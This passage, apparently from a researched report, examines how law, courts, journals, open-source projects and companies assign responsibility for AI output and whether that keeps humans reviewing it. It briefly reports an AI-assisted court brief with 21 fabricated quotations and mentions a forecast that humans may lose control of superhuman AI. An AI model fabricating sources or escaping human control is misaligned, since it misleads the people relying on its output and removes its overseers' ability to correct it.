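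If Patel is right, a developer who is learning to review code today may find by 2030 that AI does it better. On Erdil's median estimate, she would have fourteen more years of checking to do, with tools that keep improving. On either timetable, a team can keep its own record of which checks still find serious faults and drop the ones that don't.

Even if superintelligence arrived early, that wouldn't by itself make oversight unnecessary. People would no longer be able to judge much of the work by reading it, and mistakes or misbehaviour could do far more damage. Kokotajlo, who gives the highest odds of the three for superhuman AI before 2029, also thinks people will probably lose control of it unless AI companies slow down substantially.

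## Who must answer for the output, and do rules require a human?

Most rules on AI output hold someone responsible for it, but few require a person to read it. European law will soon require human oversight of AI used for decisions such as hiring, but not of ordinary coding and writing tools. Some courts go further and expect lawyers to read every source they cite, however reliable the tool. These rules will probably keep people responsible for AI output, but are less likely to ensure that they continue to check it.

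### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sorts systems by the risk their use creates. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) also requires an organisation using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

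These articles do not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exemptions for police and border control.

Most coding and writing tools aren't high-risk. The category covers safety components of regulated products and a list of sensitive uses. The list includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that repairs a library's booking page fits neither group. But the language model behind it would be high-risk in a product that ranks job applicants, or one that helps judges interpret the law and apply it to a case.

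Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers cited delays in technical standards as a main reason. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and published their first standard that month. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

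### Label the text or review it

The rule on AI-written text, Article 50(4), has applied since 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not delay it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write text that informs the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. Disclosure is not required if somebody holds editorial responsibility for the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it. A publisher can therefore comply without human review by labelling the text as AI-generated.

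Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July, publishers who leave the label off must have people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval don't count. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should also make the responsible person's or organisation's identity and contact details easy to find.

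Breaking the rule can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). The guidelines don't bind courts, but the law firm William Fry, commenting on the draft version in *Part 1*, expects regulators to follow them closely.

Suppose the library is in the EU and the council publishes its report on room use. If the manager has checked the figures and claims against the records, the council can leave off the label. If she has only corrected the grammar, the report needs one. If the report stays inside the council, the rule doesn't apply, although a wrong figure could mislead the members just as badly.

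### Who pays when software does harm

A separate European law, the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault and extends to AI and other software, according to Inside Privacy. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that anybody was careless. Neither careful code review nor the fact that an agent wrote the code is therefore a defence in itself. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) describes what this means for a one-person business in Austria. He builds his own tools with Claude Code and is about to test his first app for other users. He writes that from 9 December, anyone who sells an app will be liable in the same way as kettle makers already are.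 He can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as he controls the software.

The Directive covers only some kinds of harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. A privacy breach alone doesn't trigger liability under the Directive either, so a leak of the library's bookings would fall under data protection law.

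Many countries were also late putting the Directive into national law. Baird (2026) counted three that had finished by September and twelve with draft laws. Januschewsky reports that Austria's parliament still had no government bill five days before the deadline. A directive generally creates duties between private parties only through national law, so some injured people may have to rely on the older rules for a while.

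### Lawyers and scientists

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual claims. Using AI doesn't change that duty.

A California appeal court was stricter in *Noland v. Land of the Free* in September 2025. A lawyer had written his own drafts, used ChatGPT to improve them, and checked the results for errors with other AI tools. He didn't read the final text before filing it. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000 and held that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer "has not personally read and verified".

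By that standard, checking one AI tool with another isn't enough, and even a tool that never made a mistake wouldn't remove the duty to read. The court also refused to make the lawyer pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either. Charlotin's database of more than 2,300 similar decisions suggests that the duty often fails to prevent such errors.

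Scientific journals require a person for a different reason. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, decided in 2023 that chatbots can't be authors because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The human authors must disclose their use of AI, review what it produced and answer for it. This reasoning doesn't depend on how often the tool is wrong, so better models won't weaken it. It would weaken only if another party, such as the model's developer, agreed to answer for the paper.

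### Suppliers leave responsibility with the user

Companies that make the tools have mostly declined responsibility for the output. GitHub's terms for Copilot leave users responsible for their code, including any suggestions they accept. In its December 2024 terms for individual users outside Europe, OpenAI told users to check output for accuracy before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. It also capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year, whichever was greater. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan likewise leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent.

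Suppliers do accept some risks. Several promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output. They can estimate and partly control that risk, but they know little about what a customer's program will do or whom it could hurt.

These terms bind only the supplier and the customer. A third party injured by the software never agreed to them, and under the Directive a manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person.

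### Two open-source projects, one certificate

Contributors to Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most servers, sign off each change under the Developer Certificate of Origin to certify that they have the right to submit it. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* permits AI-assisted work but forbids AI agents from adding this sign-off, because only a human can legally certify this. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An "Assisted-by" tag names the tool and model.

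The policy also normally requires an assistant that finds a bug to try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, and state anything it couldn't do. The assistant may never send a report itself. The policy includes these steps because maintainers were wasting time on unverified reports and untested fixes. But enforcement is uncertain. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, promised to document it but not to enforce it.

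The QEMU project, which makes software that simulates computer hardware, uses the same certificate but reached the opposite conclusion. In June 2025 it decided to decline any contribution it believed contained AI-generated content. Its maintainers reasoned that the copyright status of such content was unsettled, so a contributor couldn't honestly certify a right to submit it. Human review can't solve that problem, because a reviewer who understands every line may still not know where the model got it. The maintainers left the policy open to revision, and clearer copyright law would do more to change it than better AI-generated code.

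### Company rules and Amazon's outages

Companies often require approval from a code owner, as the Claude Code team does for its most important files. Anthropic warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number, so a team that wants human approval needs to name people as code owners and keep their passwords away from agents. The team should also cancel an approval if somebody adds new code afterwards.

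Amazon tightened its rules after outages, though the details are in dispute. In December 2025, a fault interrupted a tool that its cloud customers use to track their costs. Amazon blamed a user's misconfigured access controls rather than AI, and began requiring peer review for access to live systems. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer.

Amazon's shopping site failed several times in March 2026. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. But NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, described a 90-day programme that required two reviewers for changes to about 335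 critical systems. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes a senior vice president's plan for "controlled friction" in the most critical parts of the site.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. As NDTV describes it, the two-reviewer rule depends on which system an engineer is changing, not on whether AI helped, so Amazon could have adopted it without any rule aimed at AI users. It is the more sensible of the two reported rules, because a fault in the checkout page does the same damage whoever wrote the code.

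### Does responsibility keep people checking?

The argument that accountability will preserve oversight is that people have a reason to look for mistakes if the law, a court or an employer holds them responsible. But they may still lack the time or skill to check, and several of the rules that assign responsibility can become a formality.

| Rule | What can satisfy it without close reading |
|---|---|
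| Article 14 of the AI Act | A trained person who could intervene but seldom does |
| Article 50(4) of the AI Act | A label |
| A lawyer's duty to verify citations | Nothing, but the court may never find out if the citations are correct |
| Journals' authorship rules | A declaration that the authors reviewed the text |
| Linux kernel sign-off | A sign-off that maintainers take on trust |
| Code-owner approval | A click |

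Reviewers already approve a lot of code without comment, and requiring a signature may add more such approvals. Suppose a senior engineer must approve the work of eight colleagues who each submit five changes a day. If she has two hours a day for this, she gets three minutes per change. She can't understand most of the 40 changes she signs in that time.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Amazon's account of its one AI-related retail outage shows how this can start. An engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this a "user error", but admitted that its systems had let the error spread further than they should have. Last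 Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* gives more weight to the second point, because one person acting on bad information shouldn't be able to cause so much damage. A warning to be more careful would probably have achieved little, since the engineer presumably had no sign that the page was out of date.

A rule can guard against this by requiring that the responsible person have enough time and authority, as Article 26 partly does. Someone then has to check whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist would confirm that the engineer is trained and can reject a change. An experiment could plant faults in the 40 changes and count how many she finds. Regulators will be tempted to use the checklist because it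 is much cheaper, but only the experiment would expose the three-minute problem.

### Keep the requirement, or replace it?

The alternative is to regulate results. A company would have to test its software, let outsiders audit it and pay for any harm, but it could decide for itself whether a person reads the code. The American Bar Association accepted a limited version of this approach for lawyers in 2024. Its guidance allows a lawyer who has tested an AI tool on a sample of contracts to rely on its summaries of the rest without necessarily reading every contract.

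Strict liability (liability without fault) can preserve human review where it is worth the money. Suppose 1% of changes contain a defect. Automated checks cost $5 per change and catch half of the defects. A careful human review costs another $60 and catches 60% of the rest, while signing without reading costs $2 and catches none. The table shows the average cost per change, including harm from missed defects.

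| Checks | Total if a fault costs $5,000 | Total if a fault costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $500 |
| Automated checks | $30 | $255 |
| Automated checks and an unread signature | $32 | $257 |
| Automated checks and careful review | $75 | $165 |

A company that pays for all the harm would choose human review where faults are expensive and skip it where they are cheaper, even without a rule. Requiring a signature on everything wouldn't improve either decision. Where faults are cheaper, it would tempt the company to sign without reading, which would cost $32 instead of $75.

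This works only if the company pays for the harm, and often it won't. The Directive doesn't cover lost money, and a privacy leak may go unnoticed for years. A thousand readers misled by a report may each lose too little to sue. A one-person business without insurance may be unable to pay for a serious injury. In these cases, liability gives too little reason to check the output beforehand, so the argument for requiring human review is much stronger.

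Unlike testing or compensation, a responsible person can also refuse to release something that passes every test but would treat people unfairly, and can explain the decision to those it affects. Requiring such a person also limits how much work others receive. Linux maintainers benefit if contributors must take responsibility for each report, even if some contributors don't read very carefully.

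The best arrangement probably combines liability with some required human review. Society could hold companies liable for the results of all their software, and require evidence of effective human review only where the harm is serious and compensation is unlikely to reach the people harmed. A named person or company would answer for the output in every case.

Insurers may push companies in this direction before lawmakers do. Since January 2026, American insurers have had a standard exclusion for claims arising from generative AI that they can add to general business policies. An insurer that covers these claims can set conditions, such as human review of dangerous changes, and drop them if claims data show they make no difference.

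Lawmakers have less data and disagree about what to do. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Calls for such rules had resumed by October 2026, but *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were split over bringing them back. In the United States, senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the systems, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. If suppliers had to share the cost of failures, they would have more reason to build tools that flag doubtful output, which would make the user's review easier.
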